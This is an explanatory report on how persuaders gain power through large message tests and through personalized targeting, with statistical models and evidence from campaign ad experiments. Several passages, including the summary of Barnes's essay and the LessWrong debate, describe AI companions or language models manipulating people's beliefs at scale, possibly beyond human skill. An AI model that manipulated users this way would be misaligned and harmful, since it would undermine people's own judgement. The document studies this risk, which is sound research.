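# Population-Scale Experimentation and Personalized Modeling as Sources of Persuasive Power

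## What are the two routes to persuasive power, and who thinks which matters more?

Election campaigns, advertisers, charities and governments try to change what large numbers of people believe, prefer or do. In recent years they have also been able to use large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to write messages and hold conversations. Persuaders working at this scale can improve in two ways. One is to test messages on many people and keep whatever works best on average. The other is to learn about each person and tailor the message to what that person is likely to respond to.

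Population-scale experimentation means showing different messages to randomly chosen groups of people, measuring the results and keeping what works best on average. For example, a few weeks before a vote, a campaign with ten video advertisements can recruit several thousand voters, show each of them one of the ten at random, ask everyone afterwards how they intend to vote, and spend its whole advertising budget on the ad that worked best. The campaign doesn't need to know anything about any particular voter. When a company runs this kind of comparison on the live users of its website or app, it is usually called an A/B test.

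The same campaign could instead collect facts about each voter, such as age, party and income, and build a statistical model that predicts which of the ten ads would work best on a voter of that kind. Each voter then sees the ad with the best prediction. This approach, called personalized modeling, uses data about a person to predict what will persuade them, and the campaign chooses or writes the message accordingly. Choosing among existing ads is called targeting, and writing or rewriting an ad to fit the voter is called tailoring. The term microtargeting covers both when they draw on several personal attributes at once. It became widely known through Cambridge Analytica, a consulting firm that used Facebook data to target political ads in the 2016 US presidential election. Language models change tailoring most, since few campaigns could afford to film a separate ad for every voter, but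 a model can write each voter a separate text at very little cost.

### Measuring a change of mind

The persuasive effect of a message is the average difference in opinion or behavior between people randomly assigned to receive it and a randomly assigned control group that did not. In *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024) analyzed tests that US campaigns ran in 2018 and 2020 through Swayable, a company that measures the effects of ads. The control group watched a public service announcement on a topic such as smoking or texting while driving. Everyone then rated, from 0 to 10, how likely they were to vote for a candidate or how favorably they saw one, and the researchers converted the ratings to a 0-to-100 scale. In the 2018 tests, the average ad moved vote choice by 2.3 percentage points.

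Some researchers instead report effects in standard deviations, which measure how widely people's answers spread, to compare studies that used different scales. If a share *p* of people answer yes to a yes-or-no question, the standard deviation is √(*p*(1 − *p*)). When the public splits evenly, it is 0.5, or 50 percentage points, so an effect of 2.3 points is roughly 0.05 standard deviations.

Swayable's tests are survey experiments, in which recruited people see a message and then answer questions. A field experiment measures a message's effect under ordinary conditions, such as in a social media feed or during an election. Hewitt and colleagues expect the ads they studied to have much smaller effects in the field.

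### Three comparisons that people confuse

Suppose the campaign's ten ads raise support by 2 points on average, and half the voters rent their homes and half own them. The table shows how three of the ads perform. The other seven do worse than ad A with both groups. The numbers are invented.

| Ad | Effect on renters | Effect on owners | Effect on everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 points | 3 points | 3 points |
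| B | 5 points | 0 points | 2.5 points |
| C | 0 points | 4 points | 2 points |

Compared with the control group, the average ad raises support by 2 points. Ad A, the best one, raises it by 3, so a campaign that tests its ads gains 1 point over a campaign that picks one at random. The size of that gain depends on the message effects, meaning how much better or worse each message does across everyone than the average message.

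The benchmark for fitted messages is ad A, the best general message. If renters see ad B and owners see ad C, average support rises by 4.5 points, which is 1.5 more than ad A achieves. All of this extra gain comes from the person-by-message interaction, the part of a message's effect that differs from person to person. This is separate from the possibility that some people may be easier to move with any ad. A campaign that can find those people has a reason to advertise to them first, but no reason to show them a different ad. The fitted approach also needs good predictions. If the campaign's data put one voter in three into the wrong group, the average effect drops to 3 points, the same as showing everyone ad A.

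An experiment can easily blur the last two comparisons. *Does Microtargeting Work?*, by Jacobs-Harukawa, tested five real anti-Biden ads on 28 October 2020, days before the US presidential election. The first 1,500 respondents each saw one of the five at random, and their answers trained a model that picked an ad for each of the next 900. Among respondents with no party who had not yet voted, dislike of Biden was 8.7 percentage points higher with the model's choices than with random ones. Part of such a gap could come from showing the strong ads to more people, which Jacobs-Harukawa calls "better advertisements" and which a campaign could do without any individual data. The rest comes from matching ads to people, or "better allocations". Jacobs-Harukawa attributed 98 percent of the effect on these voters to the matching, but no group saw only the single best ad, and respondents fell into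 the two groups by when they took the survey. A later study by Tappin and colleagues did include a best-ad group, comparing targeted ads with a random ad, the best single ad and a control, according to the MIT News article *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think*.

Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*, described four experiments on policy views and charitable donations, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. AI systems were more persuasive than expert humans, who matched them only when the researchers artificially constrained the AI. These results are good evidence of how persuasive language models now are in text, but by themselves they don't separate the effect of a model's general arguments from the effect of tailoring its replies to each person.

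### Generic messages or fitted ones

Some researchers think persuasive power comes mostly from messages that would work on nearly anyone. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, found no advantage in having GPT-4 tailor political messages to personal data, and suggested that the influence of current models may lie in "the persuasiveness of their generic, nontargeted messages". One explanation they offer is that the best case for a policy may rest on features of the issue that most people find compelling. In a University of Oxford news release (2024), Margetts contrasted the finding with the "grand claims" that leaders of big technology firms had made about microtargeting. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, reported that customized messages were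 "not clearly more persuasive than a generic message". A post on the LSE Impact Blog (2025) about climate communication reached a similar conclusion about very fine-grained targeting.

Someone can believe in the power of generic messages without believing in testing, because a good writer or model may produce a strong message at the first attempt. The argument for testing is that nobody can reliably predict which message will be strong. Hewitt and colleagues make this argument about campaign ads. They found that popular theories about tone, emotion or the choice of speaker explained little of the difference in how persuasive ads were, and that features that seemed to help in one election did not reliably help in the next.

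Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz, who study personalized persuasion at Northwestern and Columbia, focus instead on personalization. In a 2024 letter responding to Hackenburg and Margetts, they argued that the question is "when", not "if", generative AI can improve personalized persuasion. Matz, Teeny and colleagues had already reported in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (2024) that messages ChatGPT matched to people's psychological profiles had more influence than unmatched ones, based on four studies with a total of 1,788 participants. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts deny having called personalization ineffective.

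Teeny thinks that when personalization works depends largely on the kind of data used. In Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Mastering the Art of Persuasion?* (2026), he explained that demographic facts may be too broad to help much, while values, personality and past behavior better predict what a person will respond to. An advertiser might show a fantasy film to a science-fiction fan who dislikes dragons and elves; a system with finer data could avoid the mistake. *The Promise of Generative AI for Personalized Persuasion* (Teeny and Matz, 2026) adds that results may also depend on how complex the personalization is and how the message reaches the person. Teeny speaks of an "industrialization of influence", in which every customer could get the attention of a seller who knows them well. He also thinks that too much personalization can backfire when people find it creepy, and that AI is for now more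 useful for targeting ads than for personalizing messages.

Scholars differ on what most of their colleagues think about microtargeting. Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, write that most accept its persuasive power, but that critics dispute its central assumption that different groups respond differently to the same message. Hackenburg and Margetts cite research that found such differences to be rare, but also see a growing consensus that political microtargeting can work under some circumstances.

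### Barnes on cheap feedback and scarce time

Beth Barnes's *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021), written before the release of ChatGPT, gives an argument for each route. She wrote that persuasion suits machine learning because a system can attempt it in a short interaction and its developers can collect feedback in large volumes. They could A/B test ads, or pay people to chat with the system and then report their opinions. She calculated that at $20 an hour, $100 million would pay for 5 million hours of people's time, enough for 30 million ten-minute chats to use as training examples.

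Barnes also argued that existing persuasion is "very bottlenecked on personalized interaction time". Canvassers get a few minutes with a voter and seem to have small effects. Friends and partners probably change people's views far more, although she conceded that good data on this are hard to find. An AI companion, tutor or assistant could spend months with each user. It could matter even without superhuman skill, and she compared its possible effect to that of a charismatic and opinionated spouse.

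Barnes saw weaknesses in both arguments. Asking people their views right after a chat measures short-term effects, and people may not believe what they report or act on it. Follow-up surveys would help, and regular contact with an AI persona would make lasting changes easier to track. She also expected evolution to have left people with few weaknesses that a stranger could easily exploit in a short exchange. With roughly $100 million of dedicated effort, she gave a 30 percent chance that an influential companion bot would become possible at least a year before AI capable of long-range strategic planning, and the same chance for an assistant that people trust over their friends. She gave 15 percent to a stronger AI that half of people would come to trust above other sources after talking to it, despite a warning that it might lie. She called all three figures "very made-up numbers".

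Readers of the essay disagreed about whether A/B testing had been shown to work even in commerce. One said that direct-response marketing, such as mail and online ads meant to prompt an immediate purchase, has a long record of tests showing clear effects on revenue. Another replied that rigorous studies find tiny effects from advertising, citing one that covered 2.2 billion Google ads. This reader asked three times for the literature behind the first reader's claim, but nobody in the thread provided it.

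### Mass and individual persuasion on LessWrong

Commenters on LessWrong, an online forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk, have debated the more speculative question of how much better the best possible persuader could be than an ordinary one. The person who opened the discussion doubted that the gap is large. To them, persuasion seemed closer to tic-tac-toe, where players soon reach the limit of useful skill, than to chess, where a few players are far better than the rest, because social life is noisy and people resist persuasion. On this account, salespeople need modest skill and after that succeed mainly by finding the right audience and making many attempts.

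One reply accepted the argument for crowds but rejected it for individuals. A message for everyone can exploit only a few broad facts about the population, so extra intelligence soon stops helping. But an individual leaves a lot of data online and has conflicting preferences, which a persuader who can see the conflicts can exploit. The commenter thought markedly superhuman persuasion of individuals was feasible within about five years.

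Another commenter was more confident in mass persuasion, arguing that it clearly exists and reinforces itself because the people it persuades go on to spread and enforce the message. Strong persuasion of individuals seemed unreliable by comparison, as with cults and con artists, to which many people are much less susceptible than others. The same commenter allowed that an AI could combine the two by persuading many members of a community one at a time, which would also set off the group effect. Someone else imagined a politician who spends fifteen minutes alone with every voter and brings up what that voter already believes. In a speech, the politician has to use the same words for everyone and so relies on polling or vagueness. These arguments rest far more on analogy than on measurement, and experiments with existing persuaders could not show the upper limit of persuasion.

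### Reach as the limit

*For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that researchers have concentrated too much on how far a message moves each person who sees it and too little on how many people see it, since its mass impact depends on both. In the invented campaign, fitted ads worth 4.5 points win 900 supporters if they reach 20,000 voters, while Ad A, worth 3 points, wins 3,000 if it reaches 100,000.

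The difficulty of getting people's attention limits the two routes at different stages. A campaign that tests its ads needs a few thousand participants for the test and then a large audience for the best ad. Hewitt and colleagues point out that testing therefore mainly benefits campaigns that can pay to reach a large audience. A campaign that models individuals also needs feedback from them and a way to get different ads to different people. David Rand, a coauthor of the Tappin study, told MIT News that both are hard in politics. A platform that sells goods learns who bought them and can keep improving its targeting, whereas a campaign has much more trouble finding out what voters think and how they voted.

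## How much does a persuader gain by testing many messages and keeping the best?

Testing helps only if a campaign's ads differ in how well they persuade and the campaign can measure those differences. A campaign with ten equally persuasive ads would gain nothing from even a perfect test. If the ads differed but only fifty people saw each one, the top result would depend mostly on luck. A simple statistical model quantifies both conditions and the benefit of having more ads.

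### A model of picking the winner

Suppose a campaign has *K* messages, and their true effects follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with standard deviation σ. The campaign never sees the true effects. It sees estimates, each of which is the true effect plus a random error, and the typical size of that error is the standard error, *s*. The campaign picks the message with the highest estimate. On average, the true effect of its pick beats that of a randomly chosen message by

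gain = *m*(*K*) · σ² / √(σ² + *s*²)

where *m*(*K*) is the expected highest value among *K* random draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

The estimates contain both real differences and errors, so their standard deviation is √(σ² + *s*²), and the winning estimate lies on average *m*(*K*) · √(σ² + *s*²) above the mean. True differences account for a share σ²/(σ² + *s*²) of the variance in the estimates and, on average, the same share of the winner's lead. Multiplying the lead by this share gives the formula for the gain. With a perfect test, *s* is zero and the gain is *m*(*K*) · σ.

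The values of *m*(*K*) rise slowly. *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (Cook, 2026) tabulates the expected distance between the highest and lowest of a set of draws, which is twice *m*(*K*). Halving those figures gives 0.56 for two messages, 1.16 for five, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred. The best of ten messages is therefore expected to be 1.54 standard deviations above the average, and testing ninety more adds only 0.97. Even a million messages would give a value below 5. The gains shrink because very strong messages are rare in a normal distribution, so a campaign has to write a great many to find one slightly better than its current best.

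The gain also equals *m*(*K*) · σ multiplied by the correlation between the estimates and the true effects. In this form, the model applies to any way of ranking messages, including an expert's guesses. The gain ranges from zero for a random ranking, which has a correlation of 0, to the full *m*(*K*) · σ for a perfect ranking, which has a correlation of 1.

### How much real ads differ

The best evidence on σ comes from Hewitt and colleagues' archive of Swayable's ad tests. It holds 146 experiments, with more than 500,000 respondents, on 617 video ads made by 51 campaigns. Every ad supported a Democrat or attacked a Republican. The archive includes all of Swayable's tests of such ads in the 2018 and 2020 elections, so campaigns could not withhold tests of ads that failed.

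The raw estimates vary partly by chance. To remove this chance variation, the researchers used a random-effects meta-analysis, which calculates how much the estimates would vary from sampling error alone and treats the rest as true differences between ads. They did this separately for the 2018 races, the 2020 presidential race and the 2020 "downballot" races (those for offices below the presidency). The table gives effects on vote choice in percentage points.

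| Election | Average effect | True standard deviation (σ) | 95% interval for σ | σ within a single experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2.3 | 1.5 | 0.90 to 1.99 | 1.26 |
| 2020 downballot | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.00 to 0.85 | 0.37 |
| 2020 presidential | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.14 to 0.50 | 0.33 |

These numbers are small, with even the 2018 figure only 0.03 standard deviations of voters' answers, but they are large relative to the average effect. Taking the three contexts together, Hewitt and colleagues estimate that σ is 0.51 times the average effect, so ads are commonly about 50% more or less persuasive than average. The ratio was higher in the 2018 races and about 0.4 in both sets of 2020 races.

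The last column matters most to a campaign, which can only choose among its own ads. Some of the variation across the archive exists because one race or group of respondents was easier to persuade than another, and no campaign can exploit that. Comparing ads only within the same experiment lowers σ somewhat in 2018 and in the 2020 downballot races. In the downballot races, the data can't rule out that all the ads in a given test worked equally well.

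*What's at stake in political messaging?* (Hewitt, 2022), a doctoral thesis covering policy issues as well as elections, had already made the same point more strongly. It concludes that campaign messages have minimal effects on average, but that one message may be "many times more effective than another" for the same goal. In the 2018 races, for example, an ad one standard deviation above the average moves voters by 3.8 points, compared with 0.8 for an ad one standard deviation below. In the 2020 presidential race, the figures are 1.1 and 0.5 points.

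### Why theory can't replace the test

If strong ads shared visible features, a campaign could make more ads with those features. Hewitt and colleagues collected ideas about what works from academic research and from Swayable's meetings with campaigners. Research assistants rated each ad on features such as tone, speaker, whether it gave new facts and how "pushy" it was, and the researchers checked whether each feature was associated with a larger effect.

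Hardly any ad features had consistent effects across elections. In only one of 39 comparisons across elections did a feature have a statistically significant effect in the same direction every time. Pushier ads did more to improve how people felt about a candidate in both sets of 2020 races, but the result did not hold for how people planned to vote. Together, the main features explained between none and about a third of the variation in ads' effects on vote choice, depending on the election. A third isn't trivial, but a campaign would have needed the test results to learn which features mattered that year, and the pattern had changed by the next election.

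The researchers suggest that the political context explains this. An ad about a candidate's experience may work well just after an opponent has attacked that experience, and poorly at other times. They also acknowledge that features they did not rate might predict success better. Because nobody assigned the features at random, the comparisons could not show what would happen if a campaign remade an ad in a different tone.

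### Ten ads, with good and bad measurement

By Hewitt and colleagues' estimates, a 2018 campaign that knew exactly how well each of its ten ads worked could raise its effect from 2.3 points for a typical ad to about 4.6 for the best one, a gain of 1.54 × 1.5 = 2.3 points. Using the within-experiment σ for 2018 lowers the 4.6 to about 4.2. In the 2020 presidential race, choosing the best of ten ads would raise the effect from 0.8 points to about 1.3.

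A real test measures each ad's effect with some error. The error is largest when the public splits evenly and everyone is certain how they will vote, because answers then have a standard deviation of 50 points. The average answer of 1,000 people has a standard error of 50/√1,000, or 1.6 points. The estimated effect is the difference between two such averages, so with 1,000 people each in the ad and control groups, *s* is about 2.2 points.

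With errors of that size, the 2018 campaign still gains 1.3 of the possible 2.3 points, a little over half. The presidential campaign gains only 0.06 of a possible 0.46, or about 13 percent. It would need about 55,000 people in each group to bring *s* down to 0.3, the size of the true differences between its ads, and would then get 71 percent of the possible gain.

A campaign that only wants to rank its ads needs fewer people. Swayable compared every ad in an experiment with the same control group. If that group happens to like the candidate more than usual, every ad looks weaker by the same amount and the ranking stays the same. Only the error in each ad's own group affects the choice, so with 1,000 people per ad the 2018 campaign gets 69 percent of the possible gain and the presidential campaign 19 percent. The presidential campaign needs 28,000 people per ad rather than 55,000. Asking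 respondents about their party and political views beforehand reduces the error further, because those answers predict much of how people say they will vote. If they predicted three-quarters of the variation, 7,000 people per ad would be enough.

Campaigns usually have a fixed budget for respondents, so each extra ad leaves fewer people to judge the others. The next table shows 10,000 people divided equally among the ads. It uses the worst-case spread of answers and counts only the errors that affect the ranking.

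| Number of ads | 2018: perfect test | 2018: 10,000 people | 2020 presidential: perfect test | 2020 presidential: 10,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| 5 | 1.74 | 1.40 | 0.35 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 2.31 | 1.59 | 0.46 | 0.09 |
| 20 | 2.80 | 1.56 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| 100 | 3.76 | 1.08 | 0.75 | 0.05 |

Testing more ads always helps if the test is perfect, but with 10,000 people in the test, the 2018 campaign does best with about a dozen ads, and testing a hundred is worse than testing five. The presidential campaign gains less than a tenth of a point whatever it does. But a persuader with millions of users to test on could detect differences between messages that no ordinary survey could.

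These results assume a normal distribution, in which extreme successes are very rare. In *Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs*, Sudijono, Ejdemyr and colleagues (2024) discuss what happens without that assumption. They study a company that can adopt every change that seems to help, rather than a campaign looking for one winner, but both must choose between running more tests and putting more users in each. If a few ideas are far better than the rest, the company does better to spread users across many small tests, because even a rough measurement will reveal a huge success. If the distribution has thinner tails and users are scarce, it does better to put all of them into one test. Applying a normal model to past experiments at Netflix, and ignoring the costs of testing, the researchers concluded that Netflix should run many more tests with fewer users in each. Nobody has established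 whether political messages include such rare, huge successes. If they do, the table understates the gain from testing a hundred ads.

### Why winners disappoint

The winning ad usually looks better in the test than it is. An ad can win because it is good or because the people who happened to see it were easy to persuade, and usually both contribute. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, described this problem for decisions in general, and researchers who study A/B tests usually call it the winner's curse.

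In the ten-ad example, with 1,000 people per ad and a shared control group, the winning 2018 ad would on average appear to move voters by 5.7 points, but its true effect would be 3.9 points. The winning presidential ad would appear to move voters by 3.3 points, but its true effect would be 0.9 points. A presidential campaign that trusted its test result would think this ad was four times as persuasive as the average ad, when it was barely better.

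Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, distinguish this error from regret, the loss from failing to choose the message that is truly best. In the 2018 example, the campaign overestimates its winner by 1.8 points, but its regret is 0.7 points, since the best ad is worth 4.6 and the chosen ad 3.9. The two problems need different treatment. In their simulations, choosing the message with the highest measured effect, without any correction, worked best for keeping regret low. A campaign that must air one of ten ads therefore has no reason to wait for a statistically significant difference between them.

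Correcting the winner's estimate matters when the campaign wants to predict what the ad will achieve, such as when deciding whether it is worth its airtime. One method is shrinkage, which pulls each estimate toward the average by the share of the variance that comes from error. In the 2018 example, 47 percent of the variance comes from real differences between ads, so the campaign should keep 47 percent of the winner's lead over the average ad, which lowers its estimate from 5.7 points to 3.9. The presidential campaign should keep less than 4 percent. Since every ad had the same number of viewers, shrinkage doesn't change their order. But it requires a good estimate of σ, which takes a record of many earlier tests, since one test of ten ads is too few.

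Another method is to choose the winner with one part of the data and measure its effect with the rest. In simulations by Berman and colleagues, a refined version called cross-fitting worked best when the messages were nearly identical in strength, but no method was best in every situation. Corrections can also make an estimate less precise, so a company with a well-tested web page may be unable to tell whether a new version is better.

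The problem gets worse when an organization adds up its successes. Technology companies often total the measured effects of a year's product changes to decide which teams get more money. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026) warns that choosing the changes based on noisy results inflates these totals, and that the bias grows with the noise and shrinks as the true effects get larger. Large repeat experiments would solve the problem but cost too much, so the paper recommends a form of shrinkage that draws on earlier tests. A consultant who reports only the measured lift of winning ads will exaggerate the value of testing in the same way, even without meaning to mislead.

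### Experienced staff as an alternative

A campaign needs to test messages only if its staff can't recognize the strong ones themselves. Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024) examined whether they can in *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*. They gathered 172 written messages on 21 issues, including marijuana legalization, student debt and border security. The messages came from real sources such as advocacy groups' voter guides and politicians' social media accounts, according to Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024). The researchers measured each message's effect in a survey experiment with 23,167 people, who gave 67,215 answers.

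They then asked 1,524 political practitioners and 21,247 members of the public to predict the effects. Both groups did barely better than chance. The public greatly overestimated the effects, but once the researchers allowed for this, the practitioners were not meaningfully more accurate than the public. Of the practitioners, 91 percent had worked directly on messaging, but neither long experience nor expertise on the particular issue made their predictions more accurate.

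Part of this failure may come from noise in the measured effects. The survey produced fewer than 400 answers per message, including those of the control group, so even someone who knew the true effects would sometimes have disagreed with the measured ones. Noise can't explain why practitioners did no better than laypeople, though, because both groups were judged against the same measurements. Stafford reports in *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor*, a newsletter post about an interview with Broockman, that the experts also disagreed with one another, so a campaign can't rely on a professional consensus. Stafford suspects that campaign workers judge ads by their own reactions, although they are usually younger and far more political than the voters they want to persuade.

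Forecasts are sometimes better than this. *Politicizing mask-wearing* reports a study in which 1,034 academics, practitioners and laypeople predicted how seven messages would affect Republicans' and Democrats' willingness to wear masks. Their predictions correlated with the results, and academics and practitioners were more accurate than laypeople, but every group overestimated the effects. Seven messages on one topic are much weaker evidence than 172 on 21 issues, but the study suggests that expert judgment can sometimes be useful.

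Small tests can also be inaccurate. In the 2020 presidential example, estimates from a test with 1,000 people per ad have a correlation of only 0.19 with the true effects. A forecaster with very modest skill could match that without running a test. In 2018 the correlation would be 0.69, and the evidence does not suggest that practitioners' forecasts come close to that.

### What testing is worth to a campaign

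Hewitt and colleagues used simulations to estimate how much a campaign should spend on testing. They imagined a competitive US Senate race in which a campaign pays $15,000 to produce each ad and $2.50 for each survey respondent. Based on earlier research on television ads, they assumed that advertising without testing wins one net vote for every $200. For each combination of ads and respondents, they simulated 10,000 tests, had the campaign air the apparent winner, and counted the votes that ad would gain given its true effect. Money spent on testing came out of the airtime budget.

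With the archive's ratio of 0.51, campaigns with budgets between $500,000 and $5 million did best by spending about 10 to 13 percent of their media budget on testing. If ads hardly differed, the best share was zero. If ads differed twice as much as they did in the archive, it was 13 to 17 percent.

Testing helped better-funded campaigns more. A campaign with $1 million gained 1,581 votes from testing, on top of the 5,000 its money would otherwise have won. A campaign with $5 million gained 15,197, on top of 25,000, so five times the money brought almost ten times the gain. One reason is that a test costs the same however many people later see the winning ad. An ad that is 50 percent more persuasive adds 2,500 votes for a campaign that would have won 5,000, and 12,500 for one that would have won 25,000. The richer campaign can also afford a more accurate test. Hewitt and colleagues conclude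 that experiments increase the influence of money in elections.

Some campaigns that could benefit from testing cannot afford it. At $2.50 a person, testing ten ads on 1,000 people each costs $25,000. Testing them on 28,000 people each, the number needed in the presidential example, costs $700,000, which is more than the budget of the smallest campaign in the simulations.

The simulated gains may be somewhat generous. They assume the ratio of 0.51, but the ratios in the 2020 races were near 0.4, and the ratio within single experiments was even lower in the downballot races. Several of the researchers also have a financial interest in Swayable, which sells these tests, and two others founded a public opinion research organization. The researchers did publish results from the complete archive, including the weak ones, and filed their analysis plans in advance.

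Campaigns seem to think testing is worthwhile. The firm Swayable tested ads in 6 of the 30 closest House races of 2018 and in 20 of the 36 closest in 2022. It also worked in every Senate race that the Cook Political Report, an election forecaster, rated a toss-up in 2020 and 2022. Other firms test ads too, so the total share of close races with tested ads is probably higher.

### Strength in a survey and strength in an election

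All of these effects come from questions that people answered immediately after watching an ad. Hewitt and colleagues allow for smaller effects in a real election in their simulations, but they assume every ad's effect shrinks by the same proportion, so the best ad in the survey is also the best on television. They know of no test of this assumption, which would require field experiments on many ads. It could fail if some ads have a large effect that fades quickly while others have a smaller effect that lasts until election day, in which case a campaign that tested its ads with immediate questions would pick the wrong ones.

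Some indirect evidence suggests that the results of message tests hold up over time and outside surveys. When the researchers reanalyzed studies that had tested policy ads twice, six months apart, the ads that did better the first time tended to do better the second time. They also cite research that found that the messages that persuade people in surveys closely match those that change behavior. In the earlier thesis, Hewitt reported that online experiments detect lasting changes in attitude, not just the brief effect of being reminded of a topic.

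None of this gives the correlation between how persuasive an ad is in a survey and how persuasive it is in an election, and the value of testing depends directly on that correlation. If it were 0.5, a campaign would get only half the gain it would otherwise expect, and recruiting more respondents would not recover the other half.

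## How much do people differ in which message moves them?

The last section described each ad by a single average effect, but an ad may move some people a lot and others not at all. Only part of this variation is useful for personalized modeling.

### Splitting up a message's effect

The effect of message *j* on person *i* has four parts:

effect = μ + *a*ⱼ + *b*ᵢ + *c*ᵢⱼ

The average effect of all the messages on everyone is μ. The message effect, *a*ⱼ, has a standard deviation of σa, which the last section called σ. The person effect, *b*ᵢ, is how much more or less person *i* moves than other people, whatever the message. The person-by-message interaction, *c*ᵢⱼ, is what remains after those three, and its standard deviation is σc.

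Suppose ads move voters by 2 points on average, one ad is 1 point more effective than the average ad, and one voter typically moves 2 points more than the average voter. That ad should move that voter by 5 points. If it moves them by only 3.5 points, the interaction is −1.5 points.

The person effect adds the same amount to every ad's effect on a given person, so it matters only for deciding whom to reach. Suppose a campaign can afford to reach half the voters and knows everyone's person effect, and these effects follow a normal distribution. Advertising to the more persuadable half then raises the average effect by 0.8 standard deviations of the person effect, even if they all see the same ad.

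People may differ a lot in how persuasive they find messages overall. Stafford reanalyzed data from a study that used generative AI to customize ads to people's personalities. Ratings of persuasiveness varied greatly between people, less between ads, and least with personalization. Some of the variation between people may only reflect differences in how they use rating scales.

Personalization adds nothing when one treatment is the best option for everyone, even if it helps some people much more than others, as Li and Brunskill (2026) explain in *A Statistical Test for the Benefits of Personalizing Interventions*. Their test found no evidence of a gain from personalization in a trial that gave patients with chronic depression a drug, psychotherapy or both. An earlier analysis of the same trial, which used 50 facts about each patient, had recommended the combination for every patient. Similarly,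 a campaign would gain nothing from personalizing its ads if one ad worked best on everyone.

### The most that personalization can add

The selection model from the last section also gives a ceiling for personalization. If a campaign knows the true strength of its *K* messages, the best one beats the average by *m*(*K*) · σa. Now suppose its data on voters predict a share *r*² of the variance in the interaction. For each voter, the campaign can score every message by adding its general strength to the predicted interaction. The two parts are independent, so the scores have a variance of σa² + *r*²σc², and the highest score is on average *m*(*K*) · √(σa² + *r*²σc²) above the mean. The unpredicted part of the interaction averages out to zero, because the campaign chose without knowing it. Subtracting the gain from the best single message leaves

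gain from personalization = *m*(*K*) · (√(σa² + *r*²σc²) − σa)

With ten messages, *m*(*K*) is 1.54, so testing adds 1.54 if σa and σc are both 1. Personalizing with data that predict a tenth of the interaction variance adds about 0.08 to that, or 0.64 if the data predict all of it. The gains are small because the best general message is already a good choice for most people. In the formula, adding 10 percent to the variance raises the standard deviation by only about 5 percent.

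The table gives the gain from personalization for other values, in units of σa. The gain from testing is 1.54 throughout.

| Share of interaction predicted (*r*²) | σc is half of σa | σc equals σa | σc is twice σa | σc is three times σa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.58 |
| 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.35 | 1.13 | 2.07 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.64 | 1.90 | 3.33 |

Personalization adds more than testing only when the predictable part of the interaction has a standard deviation (*r*σc) more than 1.73 times σa, which makes the square root in the formula more than twice σa. Using Hewitt and colleagues' estimates of σa, that threshold would be 2.6 percentage points in the 2018 races but only 0.5 points in the 2020 presidential race. Personalization is therefore most likely to add more than testing when a campaign's ads are about equally strong, which is also when testing adds least.

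These figures are an illustration, not a forecast for a real campaign. They assume that message effects and interactions are normally distributed and independent of each other, and that a person's interactions with different messages are also independent. If a voter who likes one ad about jobs likes all ads about jobs, ten ads offer fewer alternatives than the formula assumes. The figures also assume that the campaign knows how strong each message is and makes the best use of its data. The formula describes a choice from a fixed set of messages. A language model that writes a new message for each person might produce closer matches than any existing message, which would mean a larger σc.

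### Presidential ads in 2016

*The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020) provides the best-known evidence that people respond alike to political ads. It reports 59 experiments that tested 49 ads on 34,000 people during the 2016 US presidential campaign. The control group watched an ad for car insurance. On average, the political ads moved opinions of a candidate by 0.05 points on a five-point scale. They moved vote choice by 0.7 percentage points, an effect statistically indistinguishable from zero.

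A small average effect could hide large effects in opposite directions, so the researchers checked whether effects varied across people and circumstances. Democrats, Republicans and independents responded by similar amounts, as did people inside and outside the battleground states. Attack ads worked about as well as positive ones, and ads from outside groups did no better than ads from the candidates. In the one partial sign of matching, Democrats' opinions moved more in response to pro-Democratic ads than to pro-Republican ones, but Republicans showed no such pattern.

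The effects on opinions of the candidates fit this pattern less well. When the researchers estimated each ad's effect separately for six groups, defined by party and by whether people lived in a battleground state, these effects varied by more than chance would explain. The true effects had a standard deviation of 0.15 points across these groups and ads, compared with 0.07 across whole experiments. Coppock and colleagues call both figures small, and on a five-point scale they are, but their ratio matters more for the choice between testing and personalization. Taken at face value, the two figures imply a standard deviation of about 0.13 between groups that saw the same ad. If all of that variation came from interaction between ad and group, personalization would add slightly more than testing under the formula above.

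There are good reasons not to take this variation between groups at face value. Some of it could be a person effect, meaning that any ad moves certain groups more than others. The groups were also small, with only about 40 people per group in each condition of an experiment with 1,000 people and four conditions. The effects on vote choice, which campaigns care about most, showed no sign of varying between groups.

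The project also shows how a false belief in strong interactions could arise. If journals had published only the statistically significant results among the 59, readers would have seen a large negative effect in May, a large positive one in October and two more negative ones that month. Theorists could easily have explained the differences by the content of the ads or the state of the race. When all the results are considered, most of the differences appear to be due to chance.

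Moral reframing means putting an argument in terms of the audience's own values, such as defending environmental laws to conservatives as a way to keep nature pure. Hewitt's thesis similarly found that the group differences predicted by moral reframing theory were unreliable and changed from issue to issue.

### The wrong traits or the wrong messages

These results may reflect what researchers have tested more than how people differ. Coppock and colleagues did not measure personality, moral values, interest in politics or how much people enjoy thinking, because they spent their budget on many short surveys. They add that these traits might not have mattered either.

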